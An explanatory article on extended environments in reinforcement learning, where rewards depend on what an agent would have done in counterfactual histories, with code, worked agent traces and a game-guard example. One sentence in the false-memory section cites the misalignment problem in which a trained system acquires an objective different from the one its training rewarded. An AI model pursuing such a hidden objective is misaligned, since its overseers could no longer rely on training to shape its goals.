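# Rewarding an Agent for Acting as It Would Have Acted in a Different History

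## How a reward can depend on what an agent would have done

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) acts, its environment returns a number (the reward), and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In most of the field, the reward depends on what has happened, such as a robot reaching a door or a game ending in a win. A small body of work studies rewards that depend on what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. In its central example, an agent gets a reward for choosing the action it would have chosen if all its past rewards had been zero. Newcomb's problem is an older, related philosophical puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects a player to make.

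Computing a reward that depends on what an agent would have done in a different history is fairly simple if the environment has a copy of the agent to experiment on, though "history" and "copy" must be defined with some care. It is not obvious how the agent could learn what earns such a reward, because it cannot observe its own conduct in events that did not take place.

### Agents, environments and histories

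*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup as a loop in which the agent uses its policy to pick an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The reward at each step, R(s, a), depends only on the current state s and the action a taken there, not on actions the agent might have taken elsewhere.

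A Q-learner, one of the simplest agents of this kind, keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow from taking each action on each observation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the observation and action it just experienced a little towards the reward it received plus the slightly discounted best estimate for the next observation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate for its current observation.

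Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) define rewards that depend on hypothetical behaviour in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (Alexander and colleagues, 2022). The sets of possible actions and observations are finite. At each step the agent receives a percept, which is a reward paired with an observation, and responds with an action. The first percept arrives before the agent has done anything. A **history** is the sequence of percepts and actions so far, ending in the percept to which the agent must now respond. A **policy** gives the agent's action for every history it could be shown, including histories that never occur. Formally, the agent is its policy, a function π that takes a history and returns an action.

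An ordinary environment is a function too. It takes the history so far, with the agent's latest action added at the end, and returns the next percept:

next percept = μ(history)

An **extended environment** takes one more input, the policy itself:

next percept = μ(π, history)

The agent still receives percepts and returns actions, so any existing agent can run in an extended environment. But μ can now evaluate π on any history and make the reward depend on the result. Alexander and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle course. In an ordinary course, spikes might come up when the runner steps on a certain button. In the extended version, there is no button, and the spikes come up if the runner would have stepped on one had it been there. Here the environment simulates the agent, the reverse of game-playing programs that simulate the environment to choose their moves.

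The history is now redundant as an input. Both functions are deterministic, so anyone who has π, μ and the number of steps so far can reconstruct it. Alexander and colleagues keep it in the definition to make the comparison with ordinary environments clear. A history, however, reveals very little of the policy behind it. With two actions and two possible percepts, 32 different histories contain exactly three percepts (2 × 2 × 2 for the percepts, times 2 × 2 for the two actions between them), and the policy assigns an action to each history. A single run passes through only one of the 32. An ordinary environment can use only that history, while an extended environment can use the policy's actions in all 32.

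### Histories an agent could not have produced

A history is **possible** for an agent if every action in it is the one the agent's policy would have chosen at that point, and **impossible** otherwise. The percepts can be anything. In the small example, the policy determines the two actions for each sequence of three percepts, so 8 of the 32 histories are possible for any one agent. The other 24 could never happen with that agent, whatever the environment did. A possible history may still never happen, because the environment may never send those percepts.

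A counterfactual history is one that differs from the real history in some stated respect. It can easily be a history that the agent could not have produced, even if only the rewards were changed. Suppose an agent repeats its last action after a positive reward and switches after any other reward. It does a, receives a reward of 1, and does a again. If we change the 1 to a 0 and leave the actions alone, the edited history shows the agent repeating a after a reward of 0, which it never does.

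In an ordinary environment, rewards never depend on what an agent would do in histories that are impossible for it. Alexander and colleagues call two agents *traditionally equivalent* if they choose the same action in every history that is possible for the first of them. This relation is symmetric, even though the definition mentions only the first agent's possible histories. Suppose the two agents disagreed in some history possible for the second, and take a shortest such history. They agree at every earlier point in it, so the first agent would also have taken the actions it records. The history is therefore possible for the first agent, so the two agree there by assumption, which is a contradiction.

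Two traditionally equivalent agents produce identical runs in the same ordinary environment, so no test built from ordinary environments can tell them apart. Both receive the same first percept, because an ordinary environment responds only to actions and neither agent has acted yet. They then take the same first action, so they receive the same second percept, and so on at every later step.

An extended environment can base a reward on what the agent would have done in a different history, as Alexander and colleagues prove with a small example. The example has one observation, o, and two actions, a and b. Before the run begins, the environment evaluates the agent's policy on a history in which the agent receives reward 0 with observation o, takes action b, and receives reward 0 with observation o again. If the policy returns action a for that history, the first reward in the real run is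 1. Otherwise, it is 0. Every later reward is 0.

Agent 1 always does a. Agent 2 also does a, with a single exception, which is the history the environment checks.

| History | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, o) | a | a |
| (1, o) | a | a |
| (0, o), a, (0, o) | a | a |
| (0, o), b, (0, o) | a | **b** |
| every other history | a | a |
| **Total reward** | **1** | **0** |

Both agents open with a, so a history that opens with b is impossible for both of them. They are traditionally equivalent, and in ordinary environments both always do a. Yet one earns 1 and the other earns 0, because their policies differ in what they would do after a history that opens with b. The reward arrives in the first percept, before either agent has acted, so neither could have done anything during the run to change it.

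The example shows that a score from ordinary environments, however many are used, leaves part of an agent's policy untested. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, the best-known theoretical score, is a weighted average of an agent's performance over all suitably well-behaved ordinary environments, so it must give both agents the same score. It would be odd to call Agent 2 worse because of this example, since the environment is contrived, and one that checked the same history but rewarded the answer b instead of a would reward Agent 2 and give Agent 1 nothing.

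### Why rewinding is not enough

An ordinary environment might seem able to get the same information by backtracking. It would send the agent down one path and record what it does, rewind to the starting point, then send the agent down a second path and compare its actions on the two.

Alexander and colleagues point out that rewinding the environment does not rewind the agent. In the obstacle course, suppose the designer first sends the runner through a room with a button to see whether the runner steps on it, then resets the course and removes the button. The runner enters the second room remembering the first, so its behaviour there may differ from that of a runner who came straight in. The designer has learned how the agent behaves after taking both paths in turn, but the reward requires knowing how it would behave on one path if the other had never happened.

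Rewinding has a further problem with impossible histories, because it lets the designer vary the percepts but not the agent's actions. Agent 1 never does b, so rewinding can't show what it would do after doing b. The environment can find this out by simulation, because π is defined on that history too and can be evaluated there directly.

Restoring the agent's memory along with the environment would solve the first problem. But a designer who can save and restore the agent already has access to it, so the result is an extended environment.

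### Simulating with a trained copy

In theory, the simulation is a single step, evaluating π on the altered history. But as Alexander and colleagues explain in their October 2021 preprint, a practical agent does not take a history as input. It has a memory, such as a Q-table or the weights of a neural network, and two operations. When it acts, it uses its memory and the current observation to choose an action, without changing the memory. When it trains, it uses the previous observation, the action, the reward and the next observation to update the memory, and the past affects its behaviour only through these updates.

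To find out what such an agent would do after some other history, one has to train it on that history. Training the real agent this way would change it, which is the same problem that rewinding has. Alexander and colleagues therefore give the environment the agent's *class*, the code from which a program can create any number of fresh, untrained copies. This takes little extra work in practice, since many standard agents are already Python classes.

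For the zeroed-reward environment, the procedure goes like this:

1. At the start, the environment creates one untrained copy of the agent and stores it.
2. The real agent takes an action.
3. The environment gives the copy the same observation and reads off the copy's action.
4. The environment compares the two actions and sets the reward, +1 if they match and −1 if they differ.
5. The environment trains the copy on the step just taken, with the reward entered as 0. The real agent trains on the same step with the reward it actually received.

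Then steps 2 to 5 repeat. A Q-learner shows how the original and the copy diverge. Suppose both use the preprint's settings (a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9) and both tables start at zero. The real agent does a and receives a reward of 1, so its entry for a rises to 0.1. The copy trains on the same action with a reward of 0, so its entry for a stays at 0. The real agent's table now ranks a above the other actions, while the copy's table still rates them all equally.

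In step 5 the copy trains on the action that the *real* agent took, even if its own answer in step 3 was different. This is necessary because the counterfactual history is supposed to differ from the real one only in its rewards. The copy's training record can therefore include actions the copy would not have chosen, so a working program can produce an impossible history without anyone intending it.

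Keeping a single copy and training it as the run goes along takes far less computing than creating a fresh copy at every step and training it on the whole altered history. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the length the preprint uses, fresh copies would need about 5 billion training updates, while the running copy needs 100,000. The shortcut works as long as the altered history grows at its end, as the real one does. Alexander and colleagues first wrote their library of 25 extended environments in something close to the pure mathematical form, found it too slow, and converted 23 of them to the faster form. The other two, one that plays the history backwards and one modelled on déjà vu, insert new material at the start or in the middle of what the copy has already learned. They need fresh copies because the order of training may affect what an agent does.

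### When the copy misleads

All of this depends on the copy reliably showing what the original would do. A mathematical function always gives the same output for the same input, but the output of a function in a computer program may depend on more than its input: a random-number generator, the time of day, a global variable, or the reply of a remote server.

Randomness alone can ruin the comparison. Suppose an agent ignores its past and tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between two actions. Its rewards don't affect its behavior, so an environment that rewards acting as if the rewards had been zero should give it the full reward of 1 per step. But if the original and the copy toss separate coins, their actions match only half the time, and the agent averages 0 per step.

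Banning randomness would rule out many useful agents, which need it to explore. Alexander and colleagues require only a weaker property, **semi-determinism**. A class of agents is semi-deterministic if any two copies created in the same run of a program, and trained identically in that run, act identically in that run. The copies may all behave differently in another run, as long as they still match each other.

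Semi-determinism applies here even though the copy and the original have different training. The environment has to determine how the original would act if its history had been the altered one. The copy is trained on that altered history, so its training is identical to what the original's would have been. Under semi-determinism, the copy therefore acts as the original would have acted.

One way to get the property is to generate a long list of random numbers when the program starts and let every copy read from it, with none able to alter it. An agent that has trained 40 times might use the 40th number, as would any copy that has trained 40 times. The coin-tossing agent and its copy then see the same toss at every step, and the agent collects its full reward. Standard agents do not necessarily behave this way without modification. Alexander and colleagues had to change the code of three widely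 used neural-network agents (DQN, A2C and PPO) to run them in their environments.

A shared random-number generator is easy to confuse with a shared list. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, single it out as a particularly treacherous case. Their training environment for computer-game characters calls a character's policy twice in one step, once for the real action and once for the action the character would have taken had it seen something different. A pseudo-random generator is a formula with an internal state that changes each time it produces a number. Suppose the policy is to go left if the number is below 0.5 and right otherwise, no matter what the character sees, and the next two numbers are 0.2 and 0.7. The real call gets 0.2, so the character goes left, but the hypothetical call gets 0.7 and returns "right". The environment records a difference and deducts a penalty,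 even though the policy treats the two scenes alike.

The hypothetical call affects more than the one comparison. It uses up a random number that would otherwise have gone to the character's next real action, so checking on the character alters its future. Alexander and Pedersen illustrate this with a penalty of zero. The extra call then has no effect on any reward, so training ought to produce exactly the character that it would have produced without the call. They prove that it does, provided that calling the policy is read-only, meaning that the call makes no lasting change. The proof fails if the random number generator advances at every call. They recommend giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only when the policy trains, never when something calls the policy. If the original and its copies also start their generators from the same state, identical training will leave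 them with identical random numbers.

Files can cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent keeps notes in a file on disk and consults them before it acts, and its copies use the same file. The original and the copy training on zeroed rewards then read each other's notes, so neither reflects a single history, and simulating the original changes how it behaves. A list of random numbers does not help, because this can happen even when the agents are not random. Alexander and colleagues advise against using extended environments to assess any agent that can inadvertently influence its own copies, because the resulting scores would be meaningless.

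## Rewarding an agent for acting as if its rewards had all been zero

Alexander and colleagues call their first example of an extended environment "Rewarding the Agent for Ignoring Rewards". After every action, the environment computes what the agent would have done if every reward so far had been 0 and everything else had stayed the same. The agent earns +1 if its real action matches and −1 otherwise.

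Let x₁, x₂, … be the percepts and y₁, y₂, … the actions. For any percept x, let x′ be the same percept with its reward changed to 0. The environment always sends the same observation, O.

μ(π, empty history) = (0, O)

μ(π, x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ) = (1, O) if yₙ = π(x₁′y₁ … xₙ′), and (−1, O) otherwise

Only the percepts have primes, because the altered history keeps the agent's real actions. Suppose an agent has taken action a twice, earning +1 and then −1. Its real history is (0, O), a, (1, O), a, (−1, O), and the altered one is (0, O), a, (0, O), a, (0, O). The environment compares the agent's third action with the action its policy gives for the altered history, which is what the agent would do next if it had taken action a twice and received zero reward each time.

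The opening reward is already 0, so zeroing it changes nothing. Every deterministic agent therefore earns +1 for its first action, and their rewards can differ only from the second action onward.

Because the observation O never changes, the agent can't learn anything from it. If the agent doesn't know the rule in advance, its only evidence about the rule is the rewards, which it has to disregard to score well.

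A reward of 0 is also different from no reward. The altered history still contains rewards, and an agent may react to a 0 as strongly as to any other reward. For example, an agent that expects +1 might treat a 0 as a bad result and change its behavior. The rule measures whether the agent acts as it would have if every reward had been 0, which is a narrower question than whether rewards affect it.

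### The program

The procedure in the previous section fits into ten lines of Python. This is the program of Alexander and colleagues, without its comments and with most of the names changed:

```
class ZeroedRewards:
    def __init__(self, Agent):
        self.copy = Agent()
    def start(self):
        return 0
    def step(self, action):
        expected = self.copy.act(obs=0)
        reward = 1 if action == expected else -1
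        self.copy.train(o_prev=0, a=action, r=0, o_next=0)
        return reward, 0
```

`Agent()` creates the untrained copy, and the number 0 stands for the observation O wherever the program sends or receives an observation. `start` sends the first observation, and `step` runs once after each action the real agent takes. The real agent's training doesn't appear in the program because it happens outside the environment, in the loop that runs the agent, using the reward that `step` returns.

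The order of the lines in `step` matters. The copy acts before it trains on the current step, so it has trained on exactly as many steps as the real agent had when it chose its action.

The copy's training data differs from the original's only because of the argument `r=0`, which replaces every reward with zero. If we changed it to `r=reward`, both would train on the same data, and any semi-deterministic agent would match its copy and earn +1 at every step. The argument `a=action` keeps the real actions in the altered history. Changing it to `a=expected` would make the copy train on its own actions instead, which is a different way of understanding "ignoring rewards".

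### Three agents

The following traces come from working through the definition by hand and aren't experimental results. Each agent has two actions, a and b, and starts with a.

- The constant agent always does a.
- The win-stay agent repeats its last action if its last reward was +1, and otherwise switches to the other action.
- The lose-switch agent switches if its last reward was −1, and otherwise repeats its last action.

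The constant agent does a on every history, real or altered, so it earns +1 at every step.

The win-stay agent does much worse:

| Step | Last reward | Real action | Action with rewards zeroed | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | a | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | a | b | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | b | b | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | b | a | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | a | a | +1 |

At step 2 the agent has just received +1, so it repeats a. On the altered history its last reward was 0, so it would have switched to b, and it receives −1 for the mismatch. At step 3 its last reward was −1. It treats −1 and 0 alike, so it switches on both histories and receives +1. That +1 makes it repeat its action at step 4, and it receives −1 again. The rewards alternate between +1 and −1 forever, for an average of 0 per step.

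The lose-switch agent earns +1 for its first action, *a*. At step 2 it repeats *a* because its last reward was +1. It would also have repeated *a* after a reward of 0, so it earns +1 again, and the same happens at every later step. It never receives a −1, so it never switches, and its run is identical to the constant agent's. Yet its policy depends on reward, because a single −1 would make it change its action.

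The constant agent's total reward grows without limit. Alexander and colleagues note that their examples therefore violate their theoretical measure's requirement that every agent's total lie between −1 and 1. They suggest discounting later rewards. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the constant and lose-switch agents would each get a total of 1, and the win-stay agent would get 1/3.

### What a perfect score shows

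A reward-ignoring agent is one whose action never depends on the rewards in its history. If it is deterministic, it always gets a perfect score, because it would have taken the same action if those rewards had all been zero.

The converse would hold if the environment checked every history. If an agent acts the same way on each history as on its zeroed version, then it must act the same way on any two histories that differ only in their rewards, because they have the same zeroed version. The agent is therefore reward-ignoring. But the environment only makes the comparison on the histories that come up in a single run. For an agent with a perfect score, the rewards in the real history are a 0 followed by only +1s, and the rewards in the altered history are all 0. Neither history ever contains a −1, so the agent's score can't depend on how it responds to punishment.

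For example, if the opening reward is 0 and the next two rewards can each be −1, 0 or +1, the agent could face 36 histories when it chooses its third action (3 × 3 for the rewards, times 2 × 2 for the two past actions). A perfect score depends on the agent's action in only two of these histories.

An agent can even reach a stream of +1s by following its rewards. Suppose the Q-learner from the previous section, with the same settings, chooses a when the two actions are tied. It explores by trying b on its first step, and its copy does the same because both read from the same list of random numbers. From then on, both choose the action with the higher estimate.

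1. The real agent earns +1 for b, and its estimate for b rises to 0.1. The copy trains on b with a reward of 0, so its table stays at zero.
2. The real agent does b again. The copy's estimates are tied, so it does a. The real agent earns −1, and its estimate for b falls to −0.001.
3. The real agent now prefers a, since 0 is higher than −0.001. The copy also does a, and the agent earns +1.

The copy's table always stays at zero, so the copy does a at every later step. For this agent, the environment now rewards a and penalizes b, which a Q-learner can learn easily. The agent lost one point, reacted to the loss, and then earned +1 at every step. Its later score is as good as the constant agent's, but it achieved that score by learning from its rewards in the ordinary way.

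We can catch some of these agents by also running them in the opposite environment, where every reward is multiplied by −1. Alexander and colleagues do this for their whole library in the October 2021 preprint, so that an agent that acts blindly can't get a positive score by luck. Here the opposite environment gives the agent −1 for matching and +1 for differing. The constant agent gets −1 at every step. The lose-switch agent also gets −1 at first, but it responds to the punishment by switching to b. It would have repeated a after a 0, so it gets +1 for differing. It then alternates between −1 and +1, so its rewards now differ from the constant agent's.

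The opposite environment would not be enough on its own, because the win-stay agent treats −1 and 0 alike and so earns −1 there at every step, just as the constant agent does. Using both environments gives stronger evidence. An agent that always earns +1 in the original and always earns −1 in the opposite has acted the same way after runs of +1s, 0s and −1s. But it could still react to a mixture, for instance by switching whenever a −1 follows a +1.

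Another possible test is to change the signs of the rewards in the history. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's dual as the agent that acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. They mainly study how to measure intelligence, and they prove that reward-ignoring agents have an intelligence of 0 on suitably symmetric versions of Legg and Hutter's measure. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) uses the term self-dual for agents whose actions stay the same when rewards and punishments are swapped.

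A self-dual agent need not ignore rewards. For example, suppose a reactive agent starts with a, switches after any nonzero reward and repeats its action after a 0. It treats +1 and −1 alike, so it is self-dual. Under the zeroed-reward rule, it earns +1 once and −1 ever after, because each real reward makes it switch when it would have repeated its action on the altered history. The lose-switch agent gets a perfect score under the zeroed-reward rule but is not self-dual, since its action changes when a +1 in its history becomes a −1. Both comparisons involve only one altered history at a time, and each misses some reward-dependent agents that the other would detect.

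### "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so"

Alexander and colleagues call the environment quasi-paradoxical. They imagine an agent that guesses the pattern and begins deliberately ignoring rewards, for as long as the rewards it receives are consistent with its guess. The puzzle is whether this agent ignores rewards, and they sum it up as "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so". They don't resolve it, and nobody seems to have published an answer since.

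Suppose, for example, that an agent initially guesses that ignoring rewards earns +1. It takes action a as long as every reward it has earned is +1. If it ever earns anything else, it drops the guess and takes action b from then on.

The agent takes action a at step 1 and earns +1. Its guess was right, so it takes a again at step 2. In the altered history, though, it earned 0 at step 1 instead of the +1 it expected, so it would have given up the guess and taken b. The actions differ, so it earns −1 and gives up the guess in reality too. From step 3 on, it takes b in both histories and earns +1 every time.

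So the agent guessed correctly and acted on its guess, but was punished at the first step where it relied on a reward to confirm the guess. Only after abandoning the guess did it receive +1 at every step from then on.

The agent could be more lenient and give up its guess only after a reward of −1. It would then keep the guess after zeros, take action a on both histories, and get a perfect score. But this agent behaves like the lose-switch agent until something goes wrong, and it too would respond to punishment. The leniency is also a little strange in an agent that has understood the rule. After the opening percept, the environment gives only rewards of +1 or −1, so a 0 is clear evidence that the agent is in a different environment.

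Both versions start with the guess. An agent that has to infer the pattern from its rewards faces a worse problem. Suppose an agent alternates between a and b for ten steps regardless of its rewards, and so earns +1 each time. If all ten rewards were +1, it concludes that it should ignore rewards and commits to doing a forever. Otherwise, it keeps alternating.

At step 11 the agent does a, as it would if it were alternating, and earns +1. At step 12 it does a again and earns −1. In the altered history the first ten rewards were 0, so the agent would not have reached its conclusion and would have alternated to b. It earns −1 at every later step too, because it keeps doing a when in the altered history it would always switch to b. It no longer looks at its rewards, so it never notices that they are negative.

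This agent does ignore new rewards, but it scores badly because it decided to do so based on old rewards, which the environment also zeroes. An environment that zeroed only the rewards after step 10 would give it +1 every time. If the agent had reached the same conclusion but continued alternating, it would have kept its perfect score, and the conclusion would not have affected its actions.

The same holds for any agent. An action earns +1 only if the agent would also have taken it had all its past rewards been 0, so nothing the agent inferred from its actual rewards changed which action it took. If acting "because I'm rewarded" means that the agent would have acted differently had those rewards been 0, then no action that earns +1 was taken for that reason.

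An agent can act because of its rewards in weaker senses of "because". The lose-switch agent keeps doing *a* because it earned +1 and not −1, a contrast the environment never tests. The Q-learner does *a* because rewards shaped its table, even though its copy picks the same action by breaking a tie. And a designer who knows the rule might build a constant agent to collect the rewards. The prospect of reward then explains why the agent has its policy, but the copy has the same policy, so zeroing the history doesn't remove that explanation.

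The guessing agent does not ignore rewards if ignoring rewards is a property of the whole policy. An agent that will stop ignoring rewards when they disappoint it is still responding to them, even while it does the same thing at every step. In everyday speech, we might say that someone who gave up reading reviews after a run of good ones now ignores reviews. The late guesser is in that position, but it collects −1s because the environment's standard is stricter. Under either standard, there is no contradiction in the environment itself, which gives a definite reward to every deterministic agent.

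### Two other readings of "ignoring rewards"

In their October 2021 preprint, Alexander and colleagues point out that "reward the agent for ignoring rewards" is ambiguous in ordinary English, and they consider it a strength of their formalism that it requires choosing one meaning. Their library contains programs for two other readings, which the January 2022 version of the paper no longer mentions.

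On one reading, "reward" means positive reward, as opposed to punishment. The preprint describes this reading only in a phrase, but the natural way to implement it is to change the positive rewards in the history to 0 and leave the negative ones alone. In the program above, `r=0` would become `r=min(reward, 0)`. An agent could then respond to punishment without penalty, since the copy would receive the same punishments.

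The other reading, the version with `a=expected`, compares the agent's nth action with the nth action it would take in a world where every reward is 0. The copy has a separate history, with its own actions as well as zero rewards.

The table gives the rewards, again worked out by hand, that four of the agents above would earn under each reading. The positive-only column uses the interpretation just given.

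| Agent | All rewards zeroed, real actions kept | Only positive rewards zeroed | Separate all-zero world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | always +1 | always +1 | always +1 |
| Lose-switch | always +1 | always +1 | always +1 |
| Win-stay | +1, −1, +1, −1, … | +1, −1, +1, −1, … | +1, −1, −1, −1, … |
| Reactive | +1, −1, −1, −1, … | +1, −1, +1, −1, … | +1, −1, +1, −1, … |

The win-stay agent shows why the separate world makes a difference. In a world where the reward is always 0, it would switch at every step, starting a, b, a, b. In reality, it gets +1 for its first a, so it repeats a when the target is b and gets −1. It then switches to b, but the target has switched back to a. The agent and the target both keep switching at every step, so they never match again and the agent gets −1 forever. Under the main rule, the comparison at each step starts from the agent's real last action, so one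 mismatch doesn't make every later action a mismatch.

The reactive agent does better in the separate world than under the main rule, and the win-stay agent does worse, so the two agents rank in opposite orders under the two readings. Asking for an agent that "ignores rewards" therefore doesn't settle which of the two comes closer unless the rule is specified.

The choice of reading doesn't matter for agents with a perfect score. Until an agent gets its first −1, zeroing only its positive rewards has the same effect as zeroing all of them. Its real actions have also matched the copy's at every step, so the copy can train on either with the same result. All three readings therefore give any deterministic agent the same rewards up to and including its first −1, and the same agents get perfect scores under all three. The readings can give different rewards only to agents that make mistakes,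 which includes most agents that have to learn.

Under the main rule, the altered history also becomes impossible for the agent at the first −1. A −1 means that the agent took an action it would not have taken on zero rewards, and that action stays in the altered history. All later rewards therefore depend on what the agent would do in a situation it could never have reached. The history in the separate all-zero world never becomes impossible, because the copy produces every action in it. The reality check, which makes an agent repeat its first action in any impossible history, takes effect from the first −1.

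## Rewarding an agent for acting as if its past, its learning rate or a visible player were different

In the zeroed-reward environment, the copy trains on the agent's real history with every reward set to 0. Alexander and colleagues also wrote one environment that reverses the order of events, one that keeps only the last few turns, and one that adds events that never happened. Another changes the agent's learning rate but not its history.

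### Reversed history

The reversed-history environment compares the agent's latest action with the one it would have taken if everything so far had happened in the opposite order. The observation is always O, and the reward is

+1 if yₙ = π(xₙyₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁ … y₁x₁), and −1 otherwise

Reversal also changes which reward seems to follow from which action. In the reversed history, each action comes just before the reward that preceded it in the real history, instead of the reward it earned. The reversed history always ends with the opening percept, whose reward is 0.

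This makes the environment easy for an agent that looks only one step back. The win-stay agent, for example, repeats its last action after a +1 and otherwise switches. On the reversed history, its last reward is always 0 and its last action is always the first one it took, a, so it would switch to b at every step after the first. On its actual history, it earns +1 for its first a, repeats a, and earns −1. It then switches to b and stays with it, earning +1 at every later step, although nothing about its behavior resembles living backwards. The same agent averaged 0 per step when the environment zeroed its rewards.

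A Q-learner has a harder start, because its table depends on the whole history. Suppose, as before, that it tries b first and chooses a when its estimates are tied. It earns +1 for its first b and does b again. In the reversed history, the first b is followed by 0, so the copy's estimates are tied and the copy does a. The agent therefore earns −1, which lowers its estimate for b to −0.001, so it does a at step 3. The copy has trained on b followed by +1 and then b followed by 0, so its estimate for b is 0.099 and it does b. The agent earns a second −1 for doing a, which its rewards had just taught it to do.

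Alexander and colleagues imagine a human version of the environment, in which a collar shocks the wearer whenever they act differently than they would if time were moving backwards. An experimenter could approximate this by rewarding a subject for speaking backwards, but the subject would only learn to imitate backward speech while still living forwards. Someone for whom time was reversed might speak normally and be puzzled by the sound of their own voice. Alexander and colleagues leave open whether people could learn to act as they would if time were reversed, and suggest that this may be beyond human ability.

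### Limited and false memories

The limited-memory environment rewards the agent for acting as it would if only its most recent k turns had occurred. The win-stay agent would do this, since it uses only its last action and reward. A Q-learner might not, because older rewards still affect its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, a discount of 0.9 and only one possible observation, each update to the action with the highest estimate keeps 99% of the old estimate. After 100 such updates, 37% of a reward's original contribution remains. A copy trained on only the last ten turns could easily rank the actions differently.

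The false-memory environment instead rewards the agent for acting as it would if additional turns, which it never sees, had come before the real ones. These turns include actions, and if the agent's policy would not have produced one of them, the altered history is impossible for that agent from the start.

An agent can earn the reward without remembering anything incorrectly, although Alexander and colleagues describe both environments as encouraging it to remember incorrectly. Suppose the false past consists of ten turns in which the agent did a and received −1, and the environment again gives +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. After this past, a Q-learner's estimate for a would be about −0.65, so the copy does b. The real agent's estimates are tied, so it does a and receives −1. That penalty lowers its estimate for a to −0.1, so it does b from then on, as does the copy, and every later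 reward is +1. The agent remembers only the one penalty it actually received for a, while the copy also remembers the ten false ones.

In a footnote to the reversed-history example, Alexander and colleagues distinguish behaving as if an experience were real from actually having it. They say this distinction brings to mind the misalignment problem that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, in which a trained system may end up with a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

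### The halved learning rate

A Q-learner's learning rate sets how far each new reward moves its estimates. In this environment, a copy of the agent trains on the agent's real history and rewards, but with half the agent's learning rate. The agent earns +1 if it does what the copy does and −1 otherwise.

The rule requires a learning rate, which the definition of an extended environment does not provide. A policy is a function, and a function has no learning rate. Two programs with different learning rates could even compute the same function. Alexander and colleagues therefore assume that the environment receives the agent's program, along with one procedure for reading its learning rate and another for changing it. They deliberately leave vague what changing the rate means in general, but most practical agents take the learning rate as a setting when they are created.

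The learning rate can affect which action looks best. Suppose a Q-learner takes action a 21 times and receives eleven rewards of +1 followed by ten of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for a ends at about −0.01, so it switches to the untried action b, which it still estimates at 0. With a learning rate of 0.05, the recent losses count for less, so the estimate for a ends at about +0.02 and it stays with a.

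An agent can't comply with the rule by reading its own learning rate and learning at half that speed, because its copy is given a halved setting and then halves it again. If the agent's setting is 0.1, the agent learns at 0.05 while its copy learns at 0.025. An agent that ignored the setting and always learned at the same rate would match its copy every time, whether that rate was 0.05 or 0.1. The environment therefore favors agents whose actions don't depend on the setting, even though it is described as rewarding agents for acting as if the setting were halved. The zeroed-reward environment similarly favors agents whose actions don't depend on reward.

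A simple Q-learner can also get a perfect score by luck. If it never explores after its first step, both it and its copy receive +1 for that step and favor the same action afterwards, though one estimates the action's value higher than the other does. They never disagree, so the 21 rewards above never arise in this environment. Agents with neural networks are a more serious test, and Alexander and colleagues tried two of them, as the next section describes.

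### Why reversing takes so much more computing

Each of these environments needs a copy of the agent trained on a particular sequence of events. The amount of computation this takes depends on whether the copy from the previous step is still useful.

| What the environment alters | What the copy trains on | Updates needed at step n |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The real history with rewards of 0 | 1 |
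| Learning rate | The real history | 1 |
| False past added | The false turns, then the real history | 1, after training on the false turns once |
| Memory limited to k turns | The last k turns | About k |
| Order of events | The whole history backwards | n − 1 |

A single running copy is enough for a false past, as it is for zeroed rewards, because the false turns come first and never change. With a memory limited to the last k turns, the oldest turn has to drop out each time, and there is usually no way to untrain a copy. A fresh copy can be trained instead, which takes only about k updates however long the run has lasted.

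Each new percept and action goes at the start of the reversed history. The environment therefore can't keep a running copy of the agent and update it at each step, because the copy would already have learned from the percepts and actions that come after the new ones.

An agent that only keeps a running total of the rewards after each action would reach the same totals in any order, so its old copy could just add the new pair. The environment can't rely on this shortcut, because it also has to work with agents like the Q-learner.

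### Pseudo-visibility

Alexander and Pedersen use a similar comparison to design a rule for computer games. In a game with **pseudo-visibility**, computer-controlled characters such as guards and soldiers can see the player but were penalized in training for reacting. A player might become pseudo-visible for a while by drinking a potion or casting a spell.

The characters train before anyone plays the game, so another character stands in for the player during training. This stand-in can act at random, follow its own trained policy, or take orders from the designer. The definition assumes that the training environment first draws the world as the character would see it without the player, and then adds the player if the player is in view. If S is the current state of the game, D(S) is the scene without the player and P(S, D(S)) is the full scene. The environment therefore always has the scene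 without the player available.

The character sees the full scene and takes an action A. If the player is pseudo-visible, the environment also asks the character's policy for the action A′ it would take on seeing D(S). The character's reward is then

r − q if the player is pseudo-visible and A ≠ A′, and r otherwise

where r is the reward the game would have given anyway and q is a fixed fine.

Only the current scene changes. The policy that chooses A′ has had the same training as the one that chose A, including every earlier encounter with the player. The fine therefore depends on what this character would do if the player were missing from view now, which might differ from what a character that had never met the player would do. Because only the scene changes, the environment can call the existing policy a second time instead of training a copy, so the check takes little compute. The result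 is reliable as long as the extra call has no side effects.

### When a guard should react

Alexander and Pedersen's first example is a guard protecting a treasure. They give no numbers, so suppose that losing the treasure lowers the guard's reward by 100, that the fine q for reacting is 20, and that reacting for one step always prevents the theft. If the player would steal the treasure with probability p when ignored, then ignoring the player lowers the reward by 100p on average, and reacting lowers it by 20. The guard therefore gets more reward on average by reacting when p is above 0.2.

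| Where the player is | Chance of theft if ignored | Expected loss | Fine for reacting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the courtyard | 2% | 2 | 20 | Ignore |
| At the door | 15% | 15 | 20 | Ignore |
| Beside the chest | 40% | 40 | 20 | React |
| Opening the chest | 90% | 90 | 20 | React |

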